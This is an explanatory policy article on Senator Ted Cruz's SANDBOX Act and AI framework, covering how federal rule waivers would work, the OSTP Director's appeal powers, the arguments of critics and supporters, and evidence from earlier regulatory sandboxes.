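# Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act and light-touch AI framework

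## What Cruz proposed in September 2025

The SANDBOX Act (S. 2750) is a US Senate bill that would let companies apply for temporary waivers of specific federal rules that impede their artificial intelligence products. The government could also modify a rule for an applicant instead of waiving it. The bill's full name is the Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation Act. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced it on 10 September 2025. The same day, he published a five-part framework for the AI legislation he wants from Congress and presented the bill as its first instalment.

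### Statutes, rules and guidance

A statute is a law that Congress has passed, often in broad terms. A rule is a binding requirement that an agency issues under a statute to fill in the detail, such as what a lender must put in a letter or how a manufacturer must test a device. In guidance, an agency explains how it reads a statute or rule, or what it expects of the firms it supervises. Guidance is not binding as a rule is, but a firm that departs from it can expect questions from its regulator.

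A bank that lends to consumers deals with a statute, a regulation and guidance. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants the reasons, and Regulation B sets out what the notice must contain. Guidance from 2011 covers how banks should manage the risks of their quantitative models, which may include the model that scored the application. The drafters of these texts did not have in mind machine-learning systems that score applicants well but are hard to explain. According to Jakub Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, the US Chamber of Commerce has asked the government to relax the duty to explain a refusal because some AI models are hard to understand fully. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wants the Federal Reserve to keep generative AI outside the 2011 guidance.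 The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, pointed to transport rules that assume a human is at the controls.

All three groups were answering a public request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) for examples of federal law that hinders AI, issued two weeks after Cruz introduced his bill. In its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), OSTP argued that most federal regimes rest on the assumptions that a person makes each decision and can explain it, that a person supervises the process, and that a product stays much the same once a regulator has tested it. Rules for medical devices, for example, are designed for separate, occasional updates and fit awkwardly with diagnostic software that changes continuously.

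OSTP sorted these obstacles partly by what it would take to remove them. Where a rule assumes a human but a company could meet its purpose another way, a waiver, an exemption or a pilot programme may be enough. Where a statute requires a human decision-maker, Congress may have to act. Where firms hold back because they cannot tell how an existing rule applies to AI, clearer guidance may solve the problem. OSTP also acknowledged that agencies may already have the power to relax their rules but not use it because they are unaware of it. It rejected "complete de-regulation" as a way to get the benefits of AI.

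Cruz's bill fits the first of these cases best. The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would let the government waive a "covered provision", which it defines as a federal agency rule together with any associated guidance, bulletins and published answers to frequently asked questions. The definition covers nearly all agency rules, even those that Congress expressly ordered an agency to write, but it does not cover statutes. A lender with a waiver from Regulation B would therefore still have to give a rejected applicant the reasons that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires.

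### Where sandboxes come from

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product under relaxed rules for a limited time, under a regulator's supervision. The company learns whether the product works with real customers, and the regulator gets some evidence about whether the original rules are needed.

The case for sandboxes starts with the burdens regulation places on newcomers. Watkins, Daniels and Slayton (2018) argue in *First in the Nation*, a law review article on Arizona's programme, that consumer protection regulators must guard against distorted markets as well as fraud, and that barriers to entry and legal uncertainty both distort markets. They say a sandbox can ease these burdens while monitoring and stronger enforcement powers continue to protect customers.

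Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, set out its plan for a sandbox in November 2015 and took the first applications in June 2016, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*. Firms entered in batches, with two six-month test periods a year. The FCA's announcement, *Financial Conduct Authority's regulatory sandbox opens to applications*, promised new firms a restricted licence for the test phase and offered individual guidance on ideas that did not fit easily within existing rules. It offered waivers, or letters promising no enforcement action, in "some cases", so a firm could go through the sandbox without having any rule lifted.

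Arizona brought the idea to the United States, also for financial products. According to *Arizona Becomes First State in U.S. to Offer Fintech Regulatory Sandbox*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, a firm had 24 months to test a product on Arizona residents, with a possible extension of up to a year. The law capped the number of customers and the amount of lending, and the state's consumer fraud statute still applied. Cruz's committee later dated the programme to 2019, but the governor signed the law on 22 March 2018, the same day the Arizona House of Representatives published *Rep. Weninger's Legislation to Advance AZ's Fintech Sector Signed Into Law* (2018).

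Wyoming followed in early 2019 with a law that mostly took effect in January 2020 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Wyoming creates fintech sandbox*, 2019). The Wyoming Legislature's *Financial Technology Sandbox Act* lets officials waive requirements in both statutes and rules, but only if those requirements currently keep the product from consumers.

In March 2021, Utah's governor signed a bill that made Utah the first state to offer a regulatory sandbox to businesses in every industry, not just finance. The state had opened a sandbox for legal services in 2020. American Action Forum's *Utah Regulatory Sandbox Proposal Is First of its Kind* gives the new programme's aims as economic growth and attracting companies to the state, and records that opponents feared weaker consumer protection. Under the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 217* (2021), a new regulatory relief office within the governor's economic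 development office can waive "laws or regulations" for a participant.

Cruz's proposal resembles Utah's programme more than the FCA's. It would be open to AI products in any industry, and the office in charge would not regulate any of the markets concerned. Unlike Utah's office, OSTP could not waive statutes. The idea of an AI sandbox predated the proposal. Kraus lists programmes running or in preparation in Spain, Brazil, Singapore, the UK, Utah and Texas, and the European Union's AI Act requires every member state to have a sandbox.

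### The White House office and the committee chairman

OSTP develops the president's science and technology policy and coordinates it across the government. It does not license products or supervise an industry. Michael Kratsios, its director at the time of the bill, was also President Trump's science adviser and had been US chief technology officer during Trump's first term. Cruz's bill would amend the 1976 law that established OSTP to put the director in charge of the waiver programme. The agencies that enforce the rules would review each application first.

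The White House had called for sandboxes seven weeks earlier, in the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, a list of measures to speed up the development and use of AI. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, recommends "regulatory sandboxes or AI Centers of Excellence" where researchers, startups and established companies can quickly deploy and test AI tools. Cruz cited this passage in support of his bill, which shares the general idea but differs in the details. Under the plan, regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission would enable the sandboxes, with technical help from the Commerce Department, and participants would commit to sharing their data and results openly. Cruz's bill would give a White House office the central role. Participants would have to report to that office and disclose certain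 risks to consumers, but the bill would not require them to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information.

The SANDBOX Act carried more weight than most bills because Cruz sponsored it. He chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, which received the bill, and a committee's chairman largely decides which of its bills get a hearing and a vote. Kraus counted about 37 percent of the Senate's AI bills in that Congress under the Commerce Committee's jurisdiction. The next two committees had 16 and 9 percent. Cruz had also steered the Take It Down Act, which targets sexually explicit deepfakes, into law. In January 2026, Kraus called it the only major AI bill Congress had passed since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *SANDBOX Act of 2025* (2025), a tracking page kept by the American Institute of Physics, lists no co-sponsor from either party.

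### The hearing of 10 September

Cruz announced both documents at a hearing on the AI Action Plan held by one of his subcommittees, with Kratsios as the only witness. The official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), records Cruz arguing that the executive branch could do only so much alone and that Congress had to legislate for the United States to stay ahead of China. He said the sandbox had "guardrails for safety and accountability" and was "not a free pass".

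The framework is formally titled "Legislative Framework for American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", according to the R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*. Its five pillars are to promote American innovation and long-term growth, protect free speech, prevent a "patchwork" of burdensome AI regulation, stop harmful uses of AI against Americans, and defend human value and dignity. The sandbox is part of the first.

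The bill and the framework have different legal standing, though news reports that day treated them together. The bill is legal text, with definitions, deadlines and procedures that agencies would have to follow if Congress passed it. The framework is a list of headings and aims with no legal force. James Erwin, in *Senator Cruz Leads on AI*, a friendly account published the day after the hearing, noted that only the sandbox bill existed in writing and that the other pillars were "broad principles" for legislation still to come. Readers can therefore check claims about waivers against the bill's text, but critics of the framework's plans for state law are objecting to legislation that Cruz had not yet drafted.

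Kratsios backed the sandbox idea. Asked why sandboxes help, he described a pilot programme for drones from Trump's first term, which he said gave the Federal Aviation Administration the data it needed for a new rule on flights beyond the operator's line of sight. Cruz then asked whether he supported "the underlying principles and goals" of having Congress establish AI sandboxes. Kratsios said yes, and that he was keen to work with the committee on "an approach to make this into law". He did not go through the bill's provisions, and no senator asked him to.

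Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether sandboxes meant solutions for specific uses of AI or a broad policy under which an "AI Czar" would be "waving a wand every day saying no and yes". Kratsios replied, "No, no, that sits with the agencies." He was describing the administration's idea of a sandbox; under Cruz's bill, the agencies would decide first, but the Director could reverse a refusal on appeal. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat whose state of Delaware had launched its own AI sandbox that summer, welcomed the effort but doubted that a federal one belonged in OSTP, "if we need one at all".

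In the same exchange, Cruz asked Kratsios whether the administration supported preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, for AI laws such as those in California and Colorado. Kratsios called a patchwork of state regulation "anti-innovation" and said the administration looked closely at preemption. The bill does not include preemption. Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI 'Sandbox' to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025) reported that it contained no ban on state regulation, two months after the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop one from that year's budget bill. The bill directs OSTP to share information with comparable state programmes and to accept joint applications from companies seeking relief from both federal and state rules.

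The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* listed the US Chamber of Commerce, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Abundance Institute as supporters. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* quoted NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, praising a bill that "cuts red tape". In the same article, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, said the bill "treats Americans as test subjects".

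Branch and NetChoice were arguing about what the waivers are. Supporters see them as temporary, regulator-supervised experiments that would show which old rules need to change, while critics see them as deregulation that would let companies escape rules that protect the public. The other dispute is whether to judge the bill on its own, as a change to federal rules, or as the first step in a plan to override state AI laws.

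## How a company would get a federal rule waived, and who decides

Most objections to the SANDBOX Act's procedure concern the OSTP Director's power to overrule an agency that refuses a waiver. How much that power matters depends on how many rules a company could ask him to waive.

### Which products and which rules

The U.S. Senate's text of the bill opens the programme to any product or service that "uses or contains, in whole or in part" an AI system, and to any business model or production method that partly uses one. A self-driving lorry would qualify, as would a chair factory that plans its shifts with AI software. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen complained in The American Prospect's *Ted Cruz Attempts to Exempt Big Tech From the Law* (2025) that the definitions could take in "almost anything that has a computer component to it".

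The range of rules a company could ask to have waived is nearly as wide. The same article found only three narrow exceptions to the bill's definition of a rule, including one for rules about an agency's own management and staff. The law firm Steptoe, writing for companies that might apply, suggested seeking relief from export controls on AI hardware, the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection rules, health privacy rules and antitrust guidance on sharing prices. A company would have to explain why it needed each waiver, but the rule would not have to mention AI.

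The bill doesn't allow waivers of statutes, which some critics have overlooked. The American Prospect's article imagined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, getting a waiver from the Clean Air Act, and an employer getting one from the ban on job discrimination in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. Both are statutes, so neither could be waived. Title VII's ban would still apply if the related rules were waived, as would a lender's statutory duty to give reasons. The mistake matters less where Congress has left an agency to set the actual limits, as it often has for pollution, because waiving the rule could remove most of the restrictions on the company.

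### From application to signed agreement

A lender that scores loan applications with an AI model might want relief from Regulation B's requirements for refusal notices. To apply to OSTP, it would have to name the provisions it wanted waived, describe the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce them, and explain why the benefits outweigh those risks. The Director could help the lender fill in the form and point out other rules that might be eligible. A foreign lender could also apply if it planned to set up a US business within 180 days of signing an agreement.

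The bill sets a deadline for each official step. The table applies these deadlines to a case in which everyone takes the full time allowed, the agency refuses, and the lender appeals the same day.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| OSTP sends the application to the agency | 14 days | 14 |
| The agency approves or refuses | 90 days | 104 |
| The Director decides the appeal | 60 days | 164 |
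| The Director supplies a written agreement | 45 days | 209 |

A refused application could therefore become a waiver in about seven months. An agency may request one 30-day extension, which would move the last date to day 239, but the Director does not have to grant it. The process can also take longer if the agency would accept the plan with better protections. The agency can recommend them, and the lender then has 60 days to revise its application and the agency up to 60 more to review it again.

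During its 90 days, the agency must seek views from the private sector and technical experts on whether the plan's potential benefits outweigh its risks. The benefits are broad, including jobs, AI innovation and the efficiency of the applicant's own business, but the list of risks is limited to health and safety risks, "risk of economic damage", and risk of unfair or deceptive trade practices.

Economic damage, the second of these, covers only "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". That would include a parked bicycle crushed by a delivery robot, but not a customer's savings lost by an AI adviser. The lost savings would count only under a different heading, if the loss came from conduct that was unfair or deceptive under federal trade law. The same would apply to a borrower whom the lender's model wrongly turned down.

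Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, has a closely similar bill, the *PIONEER Act*, which Congress Docket's *A bill to establish a regulatory sandbox program* lists as S. 3998. It would create a sandbox for all industries under the White House budget office. It uses the same narrow definition of economic damage as Cruz's bill, but agencies would weigh the risks only against benefits to consumers, and would also have to consider whether the plan protects consumers adequately. They would have 180 days for this review, twice as long as under Cruz's bill.

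If an agency missed the time limit, the Director would presume that it had no objection, and "may proceed with the application". Public Citizen's *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block* described this as automatic approval, which is a slight overstatement because the Director could choose not to proceed, and the lender would still need a signed agreement. That agreement would be weaker without a reply from the agency, however. Its terms are supposed to address the risks in the agency's record of decision, and an agency that never replied would have recorded none.

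The American Prospect's article suggested that companies could flood agencies with thousands of applications, since the bill caps neither the number of applications nor the number of rules in each. That is speculation, and each application would take some work to prepare. But Cruz's bill, unlike Lee's, does not provide for an application fee. An understaffed agency would also be under pressure to approve weaker applications, because to refuse one it would have to explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely the harm is, and why it could not approve part of the request or fix the problem another way.

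### The appeal, and the Director's own applications

On appeal, the Director would decide whether the lender's reply "sufficiently addresses the concerns" that the agency had recorded, without weighing the benefits and risks again himself. If he thought it did, he would approve the application and explain in a statement how the lender had dealt with the concerns. The bill does not define "sufficiently", so much would depend on his judgment.

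The OSTP director could overrule an agency's refusal but not its approval. If every agency involved agreed to a waiver, the bill says he "shall grant the entire application". Only the applicant could appeal, so a consumer group that thought an agency had been careless would have no one at OSTP to complain to before the waiver took effect.

Even after a successful appeal, a waiver would not take effect until the company had signed an agreement with both the Director and the head of the agency. Read literally, the bill would let an agency head who lost the appeal block the waiver by refusing to sign. The drafters probably did not intend this, since it would make the appeal nearly pointless, but they included no way to resolve such a refusal.

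The Director could also apply for waivers himself, and would need only to believe that lifting a rule would advance the development, deployment or use of AI in the United States. The agencies would review his application like any other. If one refused, he would prepare a statement answering its objections and then decide himself whether the statement was adequate. Kraus concluded that this makes agency approval a "quite surmountable" obstacle, and the bill's text supports him.

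In practice, the Director could use a waiver that began this way to suspend a rule for most of an industry. The Director would publish the waiver in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and any company could then apply to use it. Each company would need its own written agreement, but the agency would not have to review each plan afresh. The publication requirement covers only waivers the Director requested, though The American Prospect's article applied it to every waiver.

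### How long a waiver could last

A waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The Director "shall grant" a renewal unless relevant information or circumstances have materially changed, or the company has broken its agreement and cannot fix the violation. New evidence of harm might count as a material change, but weak results probably would not, so a company could keep its waiver even if the trial taught regulators very little. The agency that enforces the rule would have no formal say in renewals. Lee's bill would instead let the office in charge choose whether to renew.

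Ryan Nabil (2025), in *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, a paper for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, supports AI sandboxes but considers these waivers far too long. He notes that most financial sandboxes limit tests to between six months and two years, and he would give AI companies one to two years with a few months' leeway. He puts the maximum waiver at twelve years, which is actually the life of the whole programme, but his objection still holds. A company that is exempt from a rule for a decade while its rivals obey it has a commercial advantage, regardless of what the regulator learns.

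### What a company would still owe

Participants would have 72 hours to report any incident that harmed a consumer's health or safety, caused economic damage or involved an unfair or deceptive practice. Steptoe pointed out that the 72 hours start when the incident happens, not when the company learns of it, so a company could miss the deadline before it knew about the incident. Participants would also report to the Director shortly after a waiver began, around its halfway point and before it expired.

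Consumers would get a public notice, for example on a website. It would have to state that the company was in the programme, where to complain and, where relevant, that the product was under test and might not work as intended. Nobody would have to make sure customers saw the notice, whereas under Lee's bill people using an online service would have to acknowledge the warnings before completing a transaction.

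If a company broke its agreement, the Director would give it at least 30 days to correct the problem and could then revoke the waiver. The bill gives no other ground for revocation. A company that kept to its agreement while its product injured people could argue that the Director had no power to stop it, unless the agreement covered that kind of harm. Lee's bill, by contrast, allows immediate revocation when a participant causes significant harm to public health or safety.

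A waiver could not remove a consumer's existing right to sue for actual damages, meaning compensation for a real loss, or for an equitable remedy, such as a court order to stop the conduct. The clause preserving this right does not mention punitive damages. A participating company would also remain criminally liable for any offence the waiver did not expressly cover. Steptoe thought states could probably still enforce their own laws against the company.

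Cruz relied on protections like these when he called the sandbox "not a free pass". He went further in his opening statement at the September hearing, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*: "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI." That is true of statutes, contracts and negligence, but not of the waived rule, and waiving rules is the bill's purpose. While a company complied with its agreement, no agency could fine it, suspend its licence or prosecute it for breaking that rule, though agencies could still penalise a competitor without a waiver in all these ways.

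Steptoe noted that the text bars enforcement "during the period" of the waiver, which might allow an agency to act afterwards over what the company did while it was protected. The firm thought the drafters meant the immunity for that conduct to be permanent but had not written that into the bill. It also found it unclear whether the immunity would cover employees and suppliers.

### The case against White House control

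Critics responded on the day Cruz introduced the bill. Public Citizen objected to the Director's "unprecedented power to override any agency's rejection". The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said that the White House could "pick winners and losers" and overrule independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. The bill's text supports the second point, because its definition of an agency does not exempt independent ones. The group also warned that the programme could negate COPPA, the children's online privacy statute. Waivers could apply to the commission's rules under COPPA, but not to the statute itself.

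Common Dreams' *Advocates Warn Against Ted Cruz's Industry-Friendly 'Sandbox' for AI* quoted Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who asked who would be allowed into the sandbox and why. The Alliance is a nonprofit launched in June 2025 to educate the public about advanced AI, according to International Business Times' *Shifting the Narrative*. Steinhauser made a fuller case in *Who gets to play in the AI sandbox?* (2025), published in the conservative magazine American Thinker. He wrote that the bill would give the Director "unchecked power" and that if Meta received a waiver and Anthropic did not, the public might never learn why.

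On 9 December 2025 the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025) sent congressional leaders a letter with about 80 signatories, including the United Steelworkers, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Writers Guild of America West. They claimed that the bill could arguably reach "any law or regulation", but it would not reach laws. They also complained that applicants rather than regulators would drive the risk assessments. Applicants would write the first draft, but an agency that replied would have to list the risks itself. Their complaint about consultation is better founded, because agencies would have to consult industry and technical experts but not the people a product might harm.

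The letter also attacked a provision that would let the Director use his yearly special message to Congress to recommend rules for fast-track repeal. In September 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* repeated the charge that the bill would lead to broad deregulation.

*The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, by James Goodwin, makes the most developed argument about favouritism. Goodwin is policy director of the Center for Progressive Reform, which also signed the coalition's letter. OIRA, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, is the White House office that reviews agencies' rules. Goodwin argues that OIRA has long given businesses a way to weaken rules, but the relief went to whole industries, so companies tended to lobby together through trade associations. When waivers go to single companies, he argues, each company bargains for itself, can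 gain an edge over its rivals, and has a reason to offer the president something in return. In his example, a company that wants a waiver later donates to a presidential library.

He pointed to exemptions that the Trump administration was already granting under other powers. It had set up an email address where factories could request exemptions from limits on toxic air pollution, and had exempted Pfizer from a drug tariff after the company agreed to lower some of its prices for Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. These cases make it harder to assume that politics would not influence OSTP's decision on a lender's application, though they do not show how OSTP would decide.

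Goodwin accepts that waivers can be legitimate. Congress has long let agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Railroad Administration grant them under their own statutes. In those cases, he argued, the agency head decides and the process is more open to the public. Under Cruz's bill, the agency head decides only until there is an appeal. Goodwin's argument fits ordinary applications closely, and Nabil, who wants sandboxes to succeed, also feared that "politically connected firms" would benefit. The argument fits the Director's own applications less well, because any company could apply to use the resulting waiver.

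### How far the bill checks the Director

Before the programme opened, OSTP would have to publish detailed criteria for assessing the three risks and take public comments on them. This partly addresses the objection that waivers would be arbitrary, but the criteria would cover only the risks. OSTP would not have to publish how it would judge an appeal or choose which rules to target with its own applications, and the public would have no right to comment on individual requests. Cruz's bill also lacks the ban on unfair discrimination among applicants that Lee's bill contains.

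The requirements for reporting to Congress are stronger than Steinhauser's article suggested. Each year the Director would have to name every company with a waiver, list the rules waived, describe any harm to the public and hand over all the programme's materials. Participants would have to tell consumers that they were in the programme. According to Steptoe, the public could request application documents under the Freedom of Information Act, with the usual exemptions for trade secrets. "Unchecked" is therefore too strong, although Congress might not learn the reasons for a waiver until months after it had taken effect.

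The courts are the remaining check. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on challenging federal agencies in court, allows review of "final agency action". Cruz's bill lists four things that count: the agency's record of decision, the grant of a renewal, the Director's failure to supply an agreement, and a revocation. It does not list the Director's approval on appeal, although Lee's bill names the equivalent decision.

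Courts can probably still review the approval despite the omission, because the list is not described as complete. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defining Final Agency Action for APA and CRA Review* (2026), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. An approval on appeal ends the dispute and makes immunity from enforcement possible. A defendant could argue that nothing is final until the parties sign the agreement, but that argument would mainly delay a challenge rather than prevent it.

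OSTP would also have to count as an agency. The Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the president, and courts have treated White House bodies as agencies only when they have substantial independent authority and do more than advise him. OSTP's present role is largely advisory, but under the bill the Director would make binding decisions in his own name under authority from Congress, which suggests courts could review them. The government could still argue that Congress left the approval off the list on purpose, and a clause like the one in Lee's bill would remove the doubt.

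Even then, a challenger would need standing to sue, which broadly means showing that the decision has caused or will soon cause them a concrete injury, according to a Congressional Research Service (2025) guide to judicial review. A refused applicant could easily show this. Steptoe also expected competitors to sue over valuable waivers, and a rival lender still bound by Regulation B would have an obvious grievance. A borrower would find it harder to show an injury before the model had turned her down.

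## Whether waivers would update old rules or remove protections

Federal safety rules require the driver of a broken-down lorry to set out warning devices, such as reflective triangles, on the road. A driverless lorry has nobody to do this, but flashing lights on the cab might warn other traffic just as well. Supporters of the SANDBOX Act have rules like this in mind when they say waivers would update the law. Critics expect companies to ask for relief from rules that still protect people.

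### The case for testing rules

Agencies add rules more readily than they revise them. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) puts the collected federal rules at 190,260 pages in 2023, up from 54,834 in 1970. With that many pages, some rules have likely gone unread for years, though the page count doesn't show how many are obsolete.

The supporters' better argument is that a rule can stop anyone from collecting the evidence that might justify changing it. To find out whether lorries need the triangles, an agency has to see lorries operating without them, which its own rule forbids. A waiver would allow a trial without them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects regulators to use sandbox trials to guide long-term reform. It also thinks a standing programme would be useful in emergencies, when governments need to relax rules quickly.

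The Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* adds that temporary waivers are politically easier than permanent deregulation, which is often unpopular. Reason acknowledged that it was unclear how willing agencies would be to consider waivers.

Some of the endorsements Cruz published describe the bill less precisely. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*, Alliance for the Future made the argument above, praising the bill for freeing innovation from "outdated rules". It also credited the bill with helping to avoid a patchwork of state laws, but the bill leaves state laws in place.

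The evidence argument depends on the trials being good, and the bill does little to ensure that. Companies would report their own benefits, using "studies, surveys, financial benefits" or other measures. The bill does not require a comparison group, an outside evaluator or a test of success agreed in advance. Small trials are also poor at detecting rare harms. If 1,000 customers use a product and none is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about one in 330, at 95 percent confidence. A trial of that size may be adequate for a rule about paperwork, but it is too small for a rule meant to prevent one death in 100,000.

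### China and the early internet

Cruz has relied on broader arguments, warning in an article Kraus quotes that Chinese leadership in AI risks a world where "state-run surveillance and coercion" eclipse freedom. Kraus grants that American leadership could benefit security and growth, and that deregulation can help. But he points out that some measures against China add rules. The CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, is complex legislation, and Senator Tom Cotton has proposed requiring location tracking in advanced AI chips to stop smuggling.

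The other argument is based on internet policy in the 1990s. In a 2024 article with former senator Phil Gramm, Cruz credited President Clinton's "hands-off approach" to the internet with extraordinary growth. Clinton did sign laws that shielded online platforms from liability and temporarily barred new state taxes on internet access. Kraus replies that, in the same era, the federal government also brought an antitrust case against Microsoft and enacted a children's privacy law.

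Cruz has also said that heavy European regulation explains why America produced more of the large technology companies. Kraus thinks the timing doesn't support this, because most major EU technology rules arrived after the American companies were already dominant. He does cite a 2025 survey, commissioned by a trade association, in which 59 percent of small European technology firms developing AI said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44 percent in America. He also accepts that 27 national regimes make it hard for a European firm to grow.

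Cruz's arguments about China and the internet, even if correct, support lighter regulation in general. They are not reasons for the government to test a rule before dropping it, or to give one company relief before its rivals. Kraus finds the argument about outdated rules more promising and notes that Cruz does not emphasise it. He adds that self-driving cars arguably need "new standards, not no standards". The bill allows agencies to modify a rule for an applicant, but does not encourage them to choose that over a full waiver.

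### What a waiver could do to a credit refusal

The US Chamber of Commerce has asked to relax the duty to explain a credit refusal. This request is a good test of whether waivers would update old rules or remove protections, because the duty is split between the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers Regulation B for most lenders, and an official commentary explains it.

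| Duty | Source | Could a waiver lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the applicant the decision, normally within 30 days | Statute | No |
| Give the reasons, or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them | Statute | No |
| Make those reasons "specific" | Statute | No |
| Give the principal reasons, and not merely that the applicant missed a qualifying score | Regulation B | Yes |
| Describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered | Commentary on Regulation B | Yes |
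| Keep records of a consumer's application for 25 months | Regulation B | Yes |

With a waiver, a lender might write only that the applicant's score was too low, and argue that this reason is specific enough to satisfy the statute. The CFPB could still enforce the statute, and a court might well decide that a low score alone is not a specific reason. If the lender had relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would also require it to disclose the credit score it used and the key factors behind that score.

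The waiver would not give the Chamber what it wants. The statute requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and a lender cannot do that if it cannot tell why its model refused someone. The CFPB said in a 2022 circular that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from this requirement. A waiver could cover the circular, but only Congress can change the statute.

The applicant would still lose useful information, because she can learn what to fix from a letter citing debts too high for her income but not from one citing a low score. A modification could serve both sides better. For example, the CFPB might let the lender replace the usual list of reasons with the change in her finances that would have led to approval. That would update the rule in the way supporters describe, provided the new letter also satisfied the statute.

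### What earlier sandboxes achieved

The best-known evidence comes from the FCA's financial sandbox in Britain. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that entered later and with similar firms that never did. After entry, firms raised about 15 percent more capital and were 50 percent more likely to raise any. The researchers attributed this to investors knowing more about the firms and to lower regulatory costs or uncertainty.

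That result is respectable, but it measures money raised and does not show whether customers were better off or whether any British rule was obsolete. The FCA was also selective. It accepted 50 of the 146 applications for its first two batches, and 41 of those went on to test. Comparing firms with later entrants reduces this selection bias, since the FCA approved both groups, but firms may also have applied when they were ready to raise money.

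The British design differs greatly from Cruz's. The FCA ran the tests itself and offered waivers only in some cases, so investors may have valued its scrutiny as much as any relief from its rules. A waiver that the White House granted over an agency's objection would not give investors the same assurance.

Utah's AI prescribing pilots are closer, since they let software do something that normally requires a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that Nolla Health's AI began issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit on 5 October 2026. It can prescribe only a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew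 prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

The acne pilot is too new to have shown much, but its design addresses some of the concerns about small trials. Doctors check the system's early decisions before more than a few patients depend on it unsupervised, and sampling of its decisions continues afterwards. Cruz's bill would let an agency ask for the same stages in a written agreement, but does not require them. A federal waiver alone could not have authorised the Utah pilot, because states largely decide who may prescribe medicines.

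### From waiver to repeal

Under Section 703 of the bill, the trials could lead to permanent rule changes. Each year, by the first day after 1 May on which both chambers are in session, the OSTP Director would send Congress a special message recommending rules to repeal or amend. Any member could then introduce a joint resolution to repeal or amend some or all of them. The resolution would become law if both chambers passed it and the president signed it.

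The U.S. Senate's text is inconsistent about which rules the message could cover. Its opening sentence refers to rules that companies have been "able to operate safely without" in the sandbox, which matches the supporters' argument. But it later instructs the Director to list any covered provision that he thinks Congress should repeal, "for any reason", with a brief rationale. That could include a rule unrelated to AI that no company had asked to waive.

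The resolution could contain only rules identified under the opening sentence, so a senator could object that an untested rule did not qualify. The presiding officer would rule on the objection, and the Senate would decide any appeal without debate. A simple majority normally decides such appeals, so a majority could probably set the limit aside.

A less-noticed clause would require the Director to explain why each rule he listed as waived, or as the subject of a refused application, "should be amended or repealed". Read literally, the clause would require him to argue against every rule on both lists, including those that an agency had successfully defended. The drafters probably meant him to explain only his own recommendations.

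A committee would lose control of the resolution if it did not act within ten legislative days. The House would then debate it for two hours and vote. Congress would have 60 legislative days from receiving the message to finish considering the resolution.

Kraus wrote that repeal would need only majority votes, with "no filibusters". That seems half right. A filibuster is the use of unlimited debate to delay a vote, and ending one usually takes 60 of the 100 senators. Under the bill, the motion to take up a resolution "is not debatable", so a minority could not block the start of debate. But the bill sets no limit on debating the resolution itself. The Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn recent rules, caps that debate at ten hours. Without a similar cap, 41 senators could probably still prevent a final vote on a resolution under Cruz's bill.

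Cruz's procedure would also be broader than the Congressional Review Act, because it applies to old rules as well as recent ones. It would be less final, however, because his bill doesn't include the Act's ban on reissuing substantially the same rule without new authority from Congress.

### Is AI a pretext?

The Abundance Institute praised the bill's "real pathways for permanent reforms", but the Center for American Progress objected to them. In the center's September 2026 report, Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner called the bill a Trojan horse that uses AI as cover for an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation".

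Senator Mike Lee's PIONEER Act explicitly offers waivers to every industry. Cruz's bill is narrower, but even partial use of AI is enough to qualify, so the difference in scope will shrink as more businesses adopt AI.

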